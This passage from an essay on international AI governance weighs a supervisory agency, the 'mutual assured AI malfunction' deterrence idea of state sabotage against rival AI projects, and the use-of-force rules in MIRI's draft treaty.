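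Governments might accept this more readily than MIRI's draft, because it would let frontier development continue under supervision. But the agency would need safety standards to enforce, and nobody knows how to write adequate ones for superintelligence. If the agency required a convincing safety case, it might end up halting development anyway.

Access to chips is also a poor incentive for the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. It would work well on a country that buys all its advanced chips abroad, but China makes some of its own and American companies design most of the world's supply. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar weakness, because it let five countries keep their nuclear weapons while they negotiated towards disarmament. An AI agency could not exempt the United States and China in the same way without exempting most frontier development.

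### Sabotage and the risk of war

In the March 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, describe a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. They argue that if a rival were building an AI that could dominate a great power, that power would sabotage the project, and that because every government would expect this, none would try to race ahead. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction.

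A state would begin by spying on its rival. It could then secretly corrupt a training run, attack a data centre's computers or power supply, and finally bomb the building. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that governments keep such a conflict under control by making clear how they would escalate and by building data centres away from cities.

Deterrence works only if each side can tell what the other is doing. Even METR, working inside Anthropic with the company's cooperation, could only roughly estimate how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. A foreign intelligence service would know much less, so it might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Sabotage can also make a government more determined. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq appears to have put more effort into a secret weapons programme.

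MIRI's draft includes many of the same threats, but it sets the limits in advance and gives an accused country a chance to show that it has kept to them. Critics can still object that bombing a data centre in China or the United States would be an attack on a nuclear-armed state. Scher and colleagues reply that force would be a last resort, and clear rules would make it less likely because everyone would know what might provoke it. The draft requires an attacker to explain what it is targeting and what would make it stop, and forbids it to occupy territory or overthrow a government. Members also promise not to retaliate. MIRI considers a single superintelligence built in violation of the treaty to be as dangerous as a large nuclear war.

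That reply succeeds only if the project is dangerous enough. A strike that carried a 1% risk of nuclear war would make sense only if it reduced the chance of an equally bad AI disaster by more than one percentage point. A strike on a secret project with a 10% chance of killing everyone might meet that test. A strike on a company that used slightly more than 10^24 operations to train a model no better than those already on sale would not, yet the draft would assume that the company was trying to build superintelligence.

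The draft requires any use of force to be necessary and proportionate, but the attacker would first judge whether its own use of force met that standard, and the council would review it later. Since the council acts by consensus, the United States or China could block any finding against itself. The treaty would be safer if it reserved force for projects that inspectors had strong reason to think could cause a catastrophe, and punished smaller violations with sanctions and the loss of chips.
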